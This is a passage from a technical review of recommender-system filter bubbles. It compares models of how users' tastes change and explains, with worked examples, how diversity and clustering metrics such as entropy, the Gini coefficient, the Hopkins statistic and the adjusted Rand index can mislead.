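Users also influence one another through the recommender. In another simulation, two users looked almost the same to the system. When one visited rarely, the system had too little data to distinguish them, so it recommended similar things to both. When both visited often, it learned to treat them differently, and their tastes ended up further apart. A newcomer's tastes may therefore come to resemble those of a regular customer whom the system wrongly treats as a close match. In one simulation with 100 users, about 70 ended up with the same favourite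 item, and in another, all 100 did.

In the one-user version of the model, the recommender's estimate always matches the user's taste once both stop changing, so accurate predictions don't show that the system left her taste unchanged.

### Boredom

Repetition can also put people off. *Ex2Vec* (2023) cites research showing that exposure increases liking only up to a peak, beyond which more repetition can cause boredom. None of the models by Jiang, Kalimeris or Lankireddy and their colleagues includes such a peak. The nearest equivalent is in Jiang and colleagues' model, where some items have negative steps, so every click reduces interest from the start.

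Curmei and colleagues offer two ways to model how a user's interests change. The first is based on operant conditioning, in which rewards encourage a behaviour and bad experiences discourage it. Here, interest rises when an item is better than the user's recent experience and falls when it is worse. Suppose a shop keeps recommending whatever Ana seems to like most, which is currently a brand of trail mix. At first, each order pleases her more than she expected, so her interest and expectations both rise. Once her expectations catch up, one slightly disappointing bag is enough to start a decline. The shop keeps recommending the brand while her interest falls to almost nothing. Her expectations then drop too, until another product pleasantly surprises her and the cycle starts again.

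Curmei and colleagues found no reports of such cycles in the psychology they reviewed, so the cycles may come from the way they wrote the equations. They suggest checking for them in data from a working recommender.

Their second model covers hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure to return to its usual level. In experiments they cite, people's enjoyment of a song fell 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in, and their enjoyment of a painting fell about 12 points after three short viewings. In the model, taste moves steadily back towards a personal baseline whatever the system shows. Combined with mere exposure, this limits how far recommendations can shift a user's taste. The baseline also gives users lasting preferences, which Lankireddy and colleagues' model lacks.

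A user can tire of an item without developing wider interests. Ana may get bored with one brand of trail mix and switch to another, or buy a tent and not need a second but still want a stove. Her interest in the item would then fall while her interest in the category held steady or grew. A model that treats each item separately would count this as a loss of interest, while a model of categories might count it as reinforcement.

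Users may also notice the influence and resist it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models how users' opinions change. In its model, a user who cuts back on the platform when their opinion drifts limits the drift better than one whose use stays fixed, as long as everyone else remains passive. The models above leave out this option.

### People who narrow by themselves

In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) explain how users' choices can narrow without any change in taste. In their model, each item has a fixed value to a user, who learns that value only by trying the item and so judges untried items by similar ones. The researchers designed the model to explain evidence from MovieLens that people's choices narrow even when they don't follow recommendations.

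The paper's main example has four items arranged in a ring, such as a tent, a sleeping bag, a novel and a camping stove. The sleeping bag and stove are next to the tent, and the novel is opposite it. At first, Ana expects each item to be worth 0, with an uncertainty (variance) of 1. She then tries the tent and finds it is worth 0.5. If neighbouring items have a correlation of 0.5, she now expects the sleeping bag and stove to be worth 0.25 each and the novel 0.125. Her uncertainty falls to 0.75 for the two neighbours but only to 0.94 for the novel. The neighbours look better and safer than the novel, so she chooses one of them next.

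A bad experience can have the same effect. If the tent is worth −0.5, Ana expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the novel. If she cares only about expected value, she tries the novel. If she is cautious, she also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which is half her risk aversion times the variance. With a risk aversion of 2, the neighbours score −0.25 − 0.75 = −1.00 and the novel scores −0.125 − 0.94 ≈ −1.06. She therefore buys more camping gear even though she disliked the tent, because she is less uncertain about the gear than about the novel. She makes this choice whenever her risk aversion is above 4/3.

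In the full simulation, each user made 20 choices from 200 items. Without recommendations, consecutive choices tended to get closer together over time, especially among more cautious users. This effect disappeared when similar items did not have similar values, because trying one item then revealed nothing about those similar to it.

In this model, an item's value to a user combines a part that everyone shares with a personal part, and recommendations inform users of the shared part. These broaden each user's choices by pointing them to good items far from anything they have tried, but make users more alike because everyone gets the same recommendations.

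Among users who received no recommendations and didn't mind risk, those with the most varied choices tended to be less satisfied. They had often moved on because they disliked what they tried, while users who found something good kept choosing similar items.

The model's recommender works under very favourable conditions. It has exact data on the shared part of each item's value and on each user's beliefs, so it never has to rely on clicks that its own suggestions shaped. The result shows that good information can widen choices, but a real shop's recommendations may be too biased towards past sales to have that effect. Users in the model also enjoy each item only once, which is more realistic for films than for groceries.

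### How to tell the explanations apart

All these accounts can explain the same click log. If Ana clicks on more and more camping gear, her taste for it may have grown, or she may have learned that it suits her. The accounts' predictions differ more clearly for products she starts out disliking.

| Account | What changes | If the shop keeps showing something Ana dislikes | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
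| Jiang and colleagues, with positive steps | Interest rises with each click and falls without one | She likes it less | Interest moves ever further from neutral |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Responses go slightly beyond the system's estimate | She likes it less | Interest moves ever further from neutral, but more and more slowly |
| Lankireddy and colleagues | Taste moves towards whatever the system shows | She likes it more | Taste settles within the range of the catalogue |
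| Operant conditioning, as modelled by Curmei and colleagues | Interest rises after pleasant surprises and falls after disappointments | It depends on what she expected | Interest swings up and down |
| Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar | Only beliefs about untried items change | Her taste stays the same | Choices narrow unless she gets new information |

A shop could test these predictions by randomly choosing some categories that each shopper usually ignores and showing them more often for a few months. It would then track what shoppers searched for on their own. More searches for those categories would support mere exposure, and fewer would support the reinforcement models. The shop would have to tell shoppers that it had chosen the categories at random. Otherwise, they might search for the products because they took the recommendations as a sign that the products suited them, rather than because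 their tastes had changed.

Another test would be to give users detailed information about unfamiliar products. Reliable reviews should widen Ana's choices almost immediately if she avoids cookware only because she doesn't know which pans are good, but they should make little difference if she has lost interest in cooking. To detect boredom, researchers would need to follow the same people through many exposures and then a break, and see whether their interest peaked, declined and recovered.

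Some experimental evidence already supports the role of beliefs. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), by Aridor, Gonçalves and three other researchers, reports a field experiment on MovieLens designed to separate two effects of a recommendation: making users aware of a film, and telling them how much they are likely to enjoy it. The second effect was stronger, especially among less experienced users. An earlier version, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), explains that the researchers randomly varied which films they recommended to each user and asked what users expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommendations changed those expectations, and the expectations helped explain what users then watched.

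This is good evidence that recommendations inform people, but it doesn't rule out a gradual change in taste. To separate the two, researchers need to ask people what they expect of an item before they try it and how much they like it afterwards. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), from the same group of researchers, combines users' expectations with their ratings and the recommendations they saw, although it covers only part of the catalogue and some users were more likely to respond than others. If recommendations only inform people, their expectations should become more accurate while their opinion of a film they have already seen stays the same. A change in taste should also change how they rate that film a second time.

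## Measuring how similar recommended items are along a user's history

A shop's log for one customer can list thousands of products in the order she saw, clicked on or bought them. To find out whether her recommendations have narrowed, researchers divide the log into stretches, calculate how varied the products in each stretch are, and compare the results. How they do each step can affect whether they find narrowing.

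### Dividing a history into blocks

Dividing a user's history into months makes busy months look more varied than quiet ones. Suppose Ana clicks evenly at random across ten product categories. On average, 50 clicks in December would reach nearly all ten categories, while 10 clicks in January would reach 6.5. The number of categories falls by about a third, although neither her tastes nor her recommendations have changed.

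Interaction blocks solve this problem by dividing a user's history into stretches with the same number of items. Ge and colleagues borrowed the idea from research on MovieLens and used blocks of 200 recommended products seen, 100 clicks or 10 purchases. They discarded any incomplete block at the end of a user's history.

Blocks contain equal amounts of activity but can cover different lengths of time. Ana might make 100 clicks in a week while Ben takes two months, so his block could include a sale or a change of season that hers doesn't. Comparing only the first and last blocks also ignores everything in between. If Ana's recommendations narrowed while she was fitting out a kitchen and then widened again, the comparison would show no change.

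A sliding window shows when a change happened. *PersonaAct* (2026) had AI agents use Bilibili, a Chinese video site, from new accounts, and counted the categories in each run of 50 consecutive recommended videos. The number fell as the agents kept watching. But neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 videos, so a smooth downward curve contains less independent evidence than it seems to.

Some narrowing is also almost inevitable for new accounts, because the system starts with no information about the user and then learns what they like. Ge and colleagues removed the first two months of each user's log to allow time for this learning, but that could also have removed most of the narrowing. In *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, Wang, Huang and Sang (2025) simulated news recommenders and found that variety changed most in the first ten rounds of recommendations.

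Researchers also need a baseline for any change they measure. Nguyen (2014), in *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, describes comparing users who follow recommendations with users who ignore them, at the start and at the end, and comparing each group with itself over time. If recommendations narrow equally for both groups, a change in the season or the catalogue is a more likely explanation than following recommendations.

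### Who drops out of the sample

Users need histories long enough to fill several blocks. Ge and colleagues kept only users with at least three blocks in three months, or at least 600 recommended products seen, 300 clicks or 30 purchases. They started with 6,183 followers and 6,979 ignorers. The table shows how many remained.

| Type of block | Followers kept | Ignorers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended products seen | 5,507 (89%) | 1,910 (27%) |
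| Clicks | 5,025 (81%) | 2,452 (35%) |
| Purchases | 2,099 (34%) | 1,458 (21%) |

When Ge and colleagues measured exposure, they were therefore comparing nearly all the followers with the busiest quarter of the ignorers. The purchase results describe very frequent shoppers, and may not apply to someone who buys from Taobao once a month. (The paper's totals come to fewer than 28 purchases per remaining user, so the researchers may have applied the rule less strictly to purchases.)

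*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) compares the share of available categories each user interacted with to the median user's share. Over seven days, filter bubbles became steadily more common among people who watched fewer than three videos a day, but not among more active users. Excluding light users would have hidden this increase. But people who watch very little have little chance to reach many categories, so the measure may partly reflect how much they watch.

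### How varied one list is

Suppose the shop shows Ana ten products at the start of her history and ten at the end. The first list has 4 camping products, 3 pieces of cookware and 3 novels. The last has 8 camping products, 1 piece of cookware and 1 novel.

The simplest measure is the number of categories, which is three for both lists. Researchers sometimes divide this by the number of categories in the catalogue to get a coverage rate. If the shop has 20 categories, the rate is 15% for both lists. Both measures stay the same even though camping now dominates the recommendations. The share of the largest category reflects the change, rising from 40% to 80%.

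Category entropy uses the shares of all the categories. For each category with share p, researchers multiply p by log₂ p, then add up the results and reverse the sign:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The first list has an entropy of −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or 1.57 bits, and the last has 0.92 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied, which is 3.0 for the first list and 1.9 for the last. Some papers use natural logarithms, which would give 1.09 and 0.64 for the same lists, so their figures can't be compared with figures in bits without converting them.

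Entropy treats all categories as equally different. A list with 4 camping, 3 hiking and 3 fishing products scores 1.57 bits, the same as Ana's first list, even though its products are more alike.

Mean pairwise distance takes these differences into account. To find the distance between two items, researchers subtract the corresponding numbers in their embeddings, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. They then average the distances over every pair in the list. A list of ten products has 45 pairs. Suppose products in the same category are always 0.2 apart and products in different categories are always 1.0 apart. The first list has 12 pairs from the same category and 33 from different ones, so its mean distance is (12 × 0.2 + 33 × 1.0)/45, or 0.79. The last list has 28 pairs from the same category and 17 from different ones, so its mean distance is 0.50.

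Different arrangements of products can have the same average distance. Five tents and five novels could have a mean distance of 0.64, the same as ten products that are all 0.64 apart. The scale is also hard to interpret. On Taobao, the mean distance for followers fell from 1.0945 to 1.0882, but we can't tell from those numbers alone whether a shopper would notice.

The Gini coefficient can also measure how unevenly the items in a single list are spread across categories. To calculate it, researchers count the items in each category and add up the absolute differences between every pair of counts, taking each pair in both orders. They then divide by twice the square of the number of categories, multiplied by the average count. For the counts 4, 3 and 3, this gives 4/60, or 0.07. For 8, 1 and 1, it gives 28/60, or 0.47.

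| Measure | First list | Last list | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 3 | 3 | One category takes over |
| Share of the largest category | 40% | 80% | One of the smaller categories replaces another |
| Category entropy | 1.57 bits | 0.92 bits | Closely related categories replace very different ones |
| Gini coefficient of the categories shown | 0.07 | 0.47 | A category disappears and the rest become equal |
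| Mean pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.50 | Equally varied new products replace all the old ones |

### How a Gini coefficient can mislead

Barlacchi and colleagues calculate a Gini coefficient for each user from the number of times they consumed each item. They leave out items the user has never consumed, which can produce odd results. Someone who buys only coffee scores 0, which would mean maximum diversity under the paper's interpretation. Someone who buys coffee five times and batteries five times also scores 0. If that person then buys a novel, the score rises to 0.24, which would indicate less diversity.

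The score can also rise over time when behaviour stays the same. Suppose that each month Ana buys coffee and one product she has never bought before. After one month she has bought two products once each, so her Gini coefficient is 0. After six months she has bought coffee six times and six other products once each, so her coefficient is 0.36. A score based on her growing history would make her purchases look increasingly narrow, although she tried something new every month.

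In a two-year simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, users who relied more on recommendations generally ended with more diverse consumption than users who relied less, clearly so in music and only slightly in shopping. But when the researchers followed users whose level of reliance stayed fixed, individual diversity fell throughout the simulation, so they call the apparent gain illusory.

Comparing users with different levels of reliance on recommendations shows what the recommendations change. Following the same users over time also captures changes that have other causes. Diversity fell over time at every level of reliance, including among users who never took a recommendation. Taking recommendations therefore can't explain the entire fall, and users' accumulating histories could account for some of it.

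### Repetition and familiarity

All the measures in the table describe a single list, so they can't show whether Ana has seen the same products before. The Jaccard index can, by measuring the overlap between successive lists. If two of Ana's ten products reappear on her next list of ten, the two lists contain 18 different products, and the overlap is 2/18, or 11%. But if the shop replaces every product with a similar one, such as one tent with another, the overlap is zero even though the new list is hardly different.

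Researchers can detect that kind of repetition by measuring the average distance between new recommendations and items from the user's past. Suppose every product on Ana's last list is new but the distances follow the same rule as before. On average, these products are 0.70 from those on her first list. If the last list had kept the original mix of categories, the average would be 0.73, so the shift towards camping barely changes this measure. A list can also be completely new to a user and have almost no variety. A list of ten toys would score 1.00 because Ana has never seen toys before, but the mean distance between the toys themselves would be only 0.20.

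Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure called the click repeat rate, which is the share of a user's clicks that go to categories the user has clicked on before. They simulated clicks for seven news recommenders, using a Microsoft News dataset with 20 categories and 257 subcategories. The rates ranged from 93% to 99% for categories and from 64% to 91% for subcategories.

A high repeat rate doesn't always mean that users are stuck in the same categories. If a reader's history already covers 18 of 20 equally common categories, 90% of random clicks would count as repeats. The rate can also rise simply because a longer history leaves fewer categories to discover.

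### One user or everyone together

Measuring homogenisation and collective diversity requires comparing users or combining their activity. In the earlier three-shopper example, each pair initially shared one category out of three, a Jaccard index of 33%. The index falls to 0% if the shoppers become specialists and rises to 100% if they all buy bestsellers. In both cases, the Gini coefficient of the shop's sales across its four categories rises from 0.08 to 0.25. The Jaccard index ignores quantities, so buying one novel counts as much as buying ten.

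Catalogue coverage is the share of a shop's products that it shows to at least one user. If a shop with 100 products shows Ana, Ben and Chloe ten each, coverage is 30% when their lists don't overlap and 10% when they are identical. A product that one person sees counts as much as one that everybody sees, so coverage can stay high while most of the exposure goes to a few products. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the Gini coefficient.

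A recommender can also have low coverage without losing entropy. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, the recommender OneRec showed users fewer different toys and games than the other three systems. Yet its entropy across the most detailed categories stayed above its starting level throughout, meaning that the products it showed came from a wider mix of categories than at the start.

Researchers can calculate entropy for each user and take the average, or combine all users' lists first. If Ana sees only camping gear, Ben only cookware and Chloe only toys, each has an entropy of 0, but their combined list has 1.58 bits. It isn't always clear which method a paper used. Wang and colleagues' formula averages over users, and a list of 20 articles can't have an entropy above 4.32 bits, but they report 4.68 for one recommender. They may have combined the lists, so the number of categories per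 user is a safer guide to their results.

Anwar and colleagues measure the filter bubble effect as between-user diversity divided by within-user diversity. They first give each item's genre a position on a line. Between-user diversity is the variance of users' average positions. Within-user diversity is the variance of the positions of each user's items, averaged over all users. The table shows the calculation for two users with three items each.

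| | Ana's items | Ben's items | Between users | Within users | Filter bubble effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 9 | 0.67 | 13.5 |
| Both move towards the middle | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Both choose more widely | 0, 2, 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 9 | 2.67 | 3.4 |

The filter bubble effect falls sharply in both cases, but Ana and Ben consume a wider range of things only in the second. To tell the cases apart, Anwar and colleagues calculate homogeneity, which is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of the two diversities. Homogeneity rises from 0.11 to 0.83 when both users move towards the middle and stays at 0.11 when both choose more widely.

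Even within-user diversity can mislead when researchers report only the average. In this simulation, the average barely changed because recommendations based on past consumption narrowed the choices of users with mainstream tastes and widened those of users with niche tastes.

### What makes two products similar

Distances also depend on how researchers built the embedding. Ge and colleagues trained theirs on users' interactions with products, so products are close together if the same people tend to choose them. By that standard, a tent and a head torch are similar, while two nearly identical stoves may be far apart if students tend to choose one and wealthy retirees the other.

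The recommender can influence these distances. If the shop often recommends coffee to people who buy tents, more of them will click on both, and an embedding trained on those clicks will place coffee and tents closer together. A list containing both would then look less varied, although coffee and tents are no more alike than before.

Ge and colleagues trained the embedding once, on the whole log, so every product stayed in the same place when they compared the first and last blocks. Otherwise, the distances might have changed just because the embedding had. The recommender still influences the embedding, because the training data include clicks that it prompted.

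One alternative is to compare descriptions of the items themselves, as Noordeh and colleagues did with film tags. Distances based on tags don't shrink when a recommender leads the same people to watch two unrelated films. However, they depend on which features the tags cover, and the researchers had to leave out films without tag scores, which left 13,176 films. A shop could use product descriptions, but these might miss differences in style that matter a lot to buyers.

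A fall in diversity is more convincing if it appears with both kinds of distance. If it appears only with click-based distances, the products may be no more alike than before, and the change may be in which products the same people click on.

### Broad and detailed categories

A list can keep the same mix of broad categories while the products within each become more alike. Each list in the table contains ten products. The detailed categories, such as tents, frying pans or crime novels, are kinds of product within a broad category.

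| List | Entropy of broad categories | Entropy of detailed categories |
|---|---|---|
| 4 camping products, 3 pieces of cookware and 3 novels, all of different kinds | 1.57 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 4 tents, 3 frying pans and 3 crime novels | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits |
| 10 different kinds of camping gear | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |

Measuring only broad categories would show no difference between the first two lists, and measuring only detailed categories would show none between the first and third. Detailed entropy equals broad entropy plus the average entropy within the broad categories, weighted by each category's share of the list. In the first list, 1.57 of the 3.32 bits come from the mix of broad categories and 1.75 from the variety within them. Reporting these two parts separately would show whether the narrowing happened across broad categories or within them.

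*Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a simulated user whose interests narrowed within a category. The user began with a general interest in history, watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it wasn't about them.

Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) call this kind of narrowing a "deep" filter bubble. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, summarise their finding that, for short videos, the filter bubble is stronger when the categories are more detailed. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for news, where broad categories narrowed faster than subcategories. They attribute this to people concentrating their reading on broad topics.

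Some of this disagreement may come from the formulas. Feng and colleagues list the coverage rate as the measure in the short-video study, while Wang and colleagues count categories without dividing by the number available. After repeated rounds, the most restrictive news recommender, NAML, covered an average of 4.6 categories and 9.1 subcategories in each user's top 20 articles. The subcategories look more varied than the categories by count but much narrower by coverage rate, which is 3.5% for subcategories and 23% for categories.

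Neither comparison is fair, because 20 articles can't cover 257 subcategories. Random choice is a better baseline. If all categories were the same size, 20 random articles would cover 12.8 categories and 19.3 subcategories on average. NAML reached 36% of the random level for categories and 47% for subcategories. The other six recommenders also came closer to the random level for subcategories than for categories, which supports the conclusion of Wang and colleagues. The percentages would change with realistic category sizes, because random articles would then cover fewer categories.

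The difference between videos and news may still be real. A video app can offer thousands of clips about one narrow hobby, whereas a news site has a limited number of new articles on any one subject. Online shops could resemble either, since Ana can look at hundreds of trainers but perhaps only a few camping stoves.

### Narrowing in a recommender's own codes

Generative recommenders represent each product as a short sequence of codes and recommend products by generating such sequences, rather than by scoring products one at a time. A tent might be 12-7-3, where the first code stands for a broad group of products and the later codes narrow it down. The system learns these groups from data, so they may not match the shop's categories.

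Yang and colleagues proposed measuring narrowing by the percentage drop in the entropy of these codes, calculated at each position in the sequence, from the first round of recommendations to the last. If the first codes on Ana's list changed from a 4/3/3 split to 8/1/1, entropy would fall from 1.57 to 0.92 bits, or by 41%. They also calculate the share of all recommendations that use the most common codes.

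For one recommender in their simulation, TIGER, entropy fell by 54% for the first code, 40% for the second and 13% for the third. It chose from fewer broad groups but still varied its recommendations within them, much like the pattern Wang and colleagues found in news. For OneRec, entropy fell more evenly, by 18%, 19% and 13%.

This measure can reveal narrowing that the shop's own categories miss, but it works only for recommenders that generate codes, and it is difficult to compare two recommenders that have learned different codes. The results also depend on how the codes are built. When Yang and colleagues based them on user behaviour instead of product descriptions, TIGER ended up using fewer different codes for office products, but OneRec showed less narrowing in its detailed codes for toys and games. Changing the codes also changed what the systems recommended, so it is unclear how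 much of the difference came from the measurement.

Some of the published code entropies also don't match the formula, which averages over individual users' lists. Each list had five products, so its entropy can't exceed 2.32 bits, but the paper reports values above 6. Those values were probably calculated from all the lists combined, in which case they can't show whether any one user's recommendations narrowed.

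### Whether the user could get out

A fall in diversity can come from the recommender or from the user. Feng and colleagues point out that if Ana ignores everything except tents, even a system that responds well to her choices will show her less variety. In one of their simulations, changing users' behavior affected diversity more than replacing the recommendation algorithm did.

Bubble Escape Potential is a proposed measure for separating the two influences. The researchers used a language model to simulate 200 users and ran each one twice, for eight rounds each time. The users tried to broaden their interests in one run and relied heavily on the recommendations in the other. For each round, the researchers counted the categories shown to each user and divided the exploring users' total by the relying users' total. The score is the average of this ratio over the eight rounds. If explorers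 see 9 categories on average and the others see 6, the score is 1.5. A lower score is meant to indicate a more severe filter bubble.

The measure captures how much a user can widen their recommendations by behaving differently, but not how wide those recommendations are. A shop that showed everyone products from 20 categories, whatever they did, would score 1, and so would a shop that showed everyone products from only two.

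This could also explain why Feng and colleagues found that adding a little randomness to recommendations didn't reduce filter bubbles, a result they describe as counter-intuitive. If the random items increase variety by the same proportion for both versions of each user, the score can't change, even if everyone sees more kinds of product. Reporting the number of categories alongside the score would reveal the improvement.

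## Measuring whether users' interests have hardened

Diversity measures describe lists of products. To detect an echo chamber, researchers also need to measure users' interests near the start and end of their histories. Ge and colleagues turned each Taobao user's first and last blocks into points in the embedding space, grouped the points into clusters, and examined how the clusters changed.

### Turning a block into a point

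As before, each point is the average of the embeddings of the items the user clicked or bought in the block. Suppose Ana's first block of 100 clicks has 60 on tents, with embedding (0.9, 0.1), and 40 on frying pans, with embedding (0.1, 0.9). Her point is (0.58, 0.42). If her last block has 95 clicks on tents and 5 on pans, her point moves to (0.86, 0.14), much closer to the tents.

The average can also hide a user's interests. With 50 clicks on tents and 50 on pans, Ana's point is (0.5, 0.5), which is far from both. If camping cookware sets lie at that point, Ben could click only on those and have the same point as Ana. If Ana gave up tents and ordinary pans for camping cookware, her range would shrink from two very different kinds of product to one, but her point wouldn't move.

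Pinterest, a site where people save images called pins, found that a single embedding can misrepresent a user with several interests. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes painting, shoes and science fiction. Averaging the embeddings of one pin of each kind gives a point that best matches "energy boosting breakfast". The system therefore clusters each user's pins and keeps a separate embedding for each cluster, perhaps 3 to 5 for a light user and 75 to 100 for a heavy one. *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025), also from Pinterest, describes another user whose interests a single embedding failed to cover.

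Users often have mixed interests even within one product category. In *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation*, Meehan and Pauwels (2026) divided the products in an Amazon electronics dataset into 64 clusters and found that most users had interacted with products from at least three of them.

Averaging also pulls users with broad interests towards the middle of the space, while specialists stay near the edge. If many users narrow their interests, the population can therefore spread outwards even if nobody develops a new interest.

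### Sorting the points into clusters

K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters, K. According to *Clustering*, the guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, the method starts with K provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving.

Suppose six shoppers lie on a line from camping gear to cookware. Ana, Ben and Chloe are at 1, 2 and 3, and Dev, Ella and Finn are at 9, 10 and 11. We use k-means to find two clusters, starting with centres at 1 and 2. Only Ana is closer to the first centre, so the second moves to 7, the average of the other five. Ben and Chloe are now closer to the first centre and join Ana's cluster. The centres move to 2 and 10, and the clusters stop changing.

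The method is designed to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its centre, which is 4 here. Poorly chosen starting centres can lead to a worse solution, so researchers usually run it several times. It works best when clusters are round and equally spread out. A shop's customers may not fit that description if they include one large mainstream crowd and a few tight groups of hobbyists.

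Schubert (2022) warns in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that k-means always returns the number of clusters requested, so it can look successful even when the data have no clusters. Ge and colleagues therefore first checked whether their users formed clusters at all, and then how many.

### Are there any clusters?

The Hopkins statistic compares the data with points scattered at random. Researchers pick m real users and measure the distance w from each to the nearest other user. They also pick m random locations and measure the distance u from each to the nearest user. In a space with D dimensions, the statistic is

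H = Σuᴰ / (Σuᴰ + Σwᴰ)

If users form tight clusters, each has a close neighbour, while most random locations fall in empty space. The u distances are then much larger than the w distances, and H approaches 1. H is about 0.5 for randomly scattered users and lower for evenly spaced ones.

Wright (2022), in *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?*, works through an example with redwood seedlings on a plot. Three random locations were 0.158, 0.085 and 0.078 from the nearest seedling, and three seedlings were 0.120, 0.028 and 0.028 from their nearest neighbours. Squaring these distances, because the plot has two dimensions, and adding them up gives 0.038 for the locations and 0.016 for the seedlings. H is therefore 0.038/(0.038 + 0.016), or about 0.71. Over 100 repeated samples, H averaged 0.79.

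The formula in the Taobao paper is inverted. Its numerator contains the distances from real users, so clustered data would score close to 0, but according to the text, a score close to 1 means strong clustering. Under the printed formula, the paper's scores of 0.72 to 0.78 would mean that Taobao users were spaced more evenly than chance, which is less likely than a misprint.

The exponent matters too. Wright found that some papers and software leave it out, which is wrong for data with more than one dimension. The Taobao formula has a D in the right position, but it seems to be a label rather than a power. If all the u distances are equal and all the w distances are equal, a score of 0.77 without an exponent means that random locations are 3.3 times as far from the nearest user as real users are. Under the same assumption, with the correct exponent and 100 dimensions, the same score means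 they are only 1.2% farther away.

Even a correctly calculated score near 0.75 may not indicate separate groups. Wright scattered points evenly over a square and got 0.51. He then kept only the points inside a circle and got 0.75, because some random locations fell in the empty corners. Users' average embeddings are unlikely to fill a box, and Wright warns that these edge problems get worse as the number of dimensions increases. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) adds that a single dense cluster can score highly, although dividing it would be pointless.

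### How many clusters?

More clusters always allow a closer fit, and giving every user their own cluster would fit perfectly. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) weighs the fit against the number of clusters:

BIC = ln L − (p/2) ln N

L is the likelihood of the data under the model, p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and N is the number of users. The best K has the highest BIC. (Many textbooks multiply the formula by −2, so that the lowest value is best.) If the clusters are round and have the same spread, the model estimates D coordinates for each of the K centres, K − 1 relative sizes and one variance, so p is K(D + 1).

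With 2,000 users and two dimensions, each extra cluster has to raise ln L by more than 11.4 (1.5 × ln 2,000). With 100 dimensions, the threshold is 384. The gain in ln L from an extra cluster grows roughly in proportion to the number of users, but the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so a larger sample usually supports more clusters. Ge and colleagues avoided this source of bias by reducing the number of followers to match the number of ignorers.

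BIC doesn't reliably detect that there are no clusters. X-means extends k-means by choosing K itself, and Schubert tested a version of BIC from it on evenly scattered points. That version chose 9 clusters when the limit was 10, and 25 when the limit was 25. Schubert says it seems to contain an error, and a corrected version chose a single cluster. The Taobao paper's BIC formula also appears to have misprints, including a variance that adds up distances without squaring them, so it is hard to tell which version the researchers used.

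Their BIC curves were also nearly flat around the maximum, so there was little basis for choosing between neighbouring values of K. They sensibly repeated the analysis for every K from five below the best value to five above it.

### How tight and separate are the clusters?

The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them:

CH = [SSB/(K − 1)] / [SSW/(N − K)]

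The within-cluster sum of squares (SSW) is the sum of squared distances from users to their own cluster's centre. The between-cluster sum of squares (SSB) is the sum of squared distances from each cluster's centre to the average of all users, with each distance weighted by the number of users in the cluster after squaring. A higher SSB relative to SSW means tighter or more widely separated clusters.

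The six shoppers have an overall average of 6, so SSB is 3 × 4² + 3 × 4², or 96. SSW is 4, so the index is (96/1)/(4/4), or 96.

The formula printed in the Taobao paper leaves out the cluster sizes, so a cluster of 5 users would count as much as a cluster of 500 at the same distance from the centre. For the six shoppers, both SSB and the index would be 32. With about 1,960 users in 20 equal clusters, as in the paper's analysis of ignorers' clicks, the printed formula would give scores 98 times lower than the standard one. The paper reports falls of around 50 points. If those came from the printed formula, the standard index would have fallen by nearly 5,000, so the researchers probably used the standard version.

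The index depends on K even when the users stay in the same place. Dividing the six shoppers into three clusters instead of two lowers it from 96 to 58.5. Researchers should therefore compare two groups of users at the same K. Ge and colleagues instead compared followers at 19 to 29 clusters with ignorers at 15 to 25, and reported that the index fell less for followers' clicks than for ignorers'. With 20 clusters for both groups, it fell more for followers (by 52.2, against 50.7 for ignorers).

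They also kept every user in their original cluster when they calculated the index for the last block. K-means had fitted those clusters to the first block, so almost any movement would lower the index. Suppose Chloe and Dev swap places, putting Chloe at 9 and Dev at 3. With the original clusters, the index drops from 96 to 1.3. But the six positions are the same, so running k-means again gives an index of 96. The index with the original clusters mainly shows how far people have moved from their former neighbours, while the index with new clusters shows how separate the groups are now.

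### Do the same people stay together?

The adjusted Rand index compares two ways of grouping the same users. Ge and colleagues ran k-means separately on the first and last blocks and used this index to measure how well the two groupings agreed. It considers pairs of users, so the clusters' names don't matter:

ARI = (S − E) / (½(P + Q) − E), where E = PQ/T

P is the number of pairs that share a cluster in the first grouping, Q is the number that share one in the second, and S is the number that share one in both. T is the total number of pairs, and E is the value of S expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

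After Chloe and Dev swap places, one cluster is Ana, Ben and Dev, and the other is Chloe, Ella and Finn. Six people make 15 pairs. Each grouping puts 6 pairs together, but only 2 pairs are together in both groupings, Ana with Ben and Ella with Finn. Chance would give 6 × 6/15, or 2.4 pairs, on average. The index is therefore (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4), or −0.11.

*Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) expresses the same index in terms of agreement. The two groupings agree on a pair of shoppers if both put them together or both keep them apart. Here they agree on 7 of the 15 pairs, or 47%. The agreement expected by chance is 52%, so the score is negative, even though four of the six shoppers stayed in their original group.

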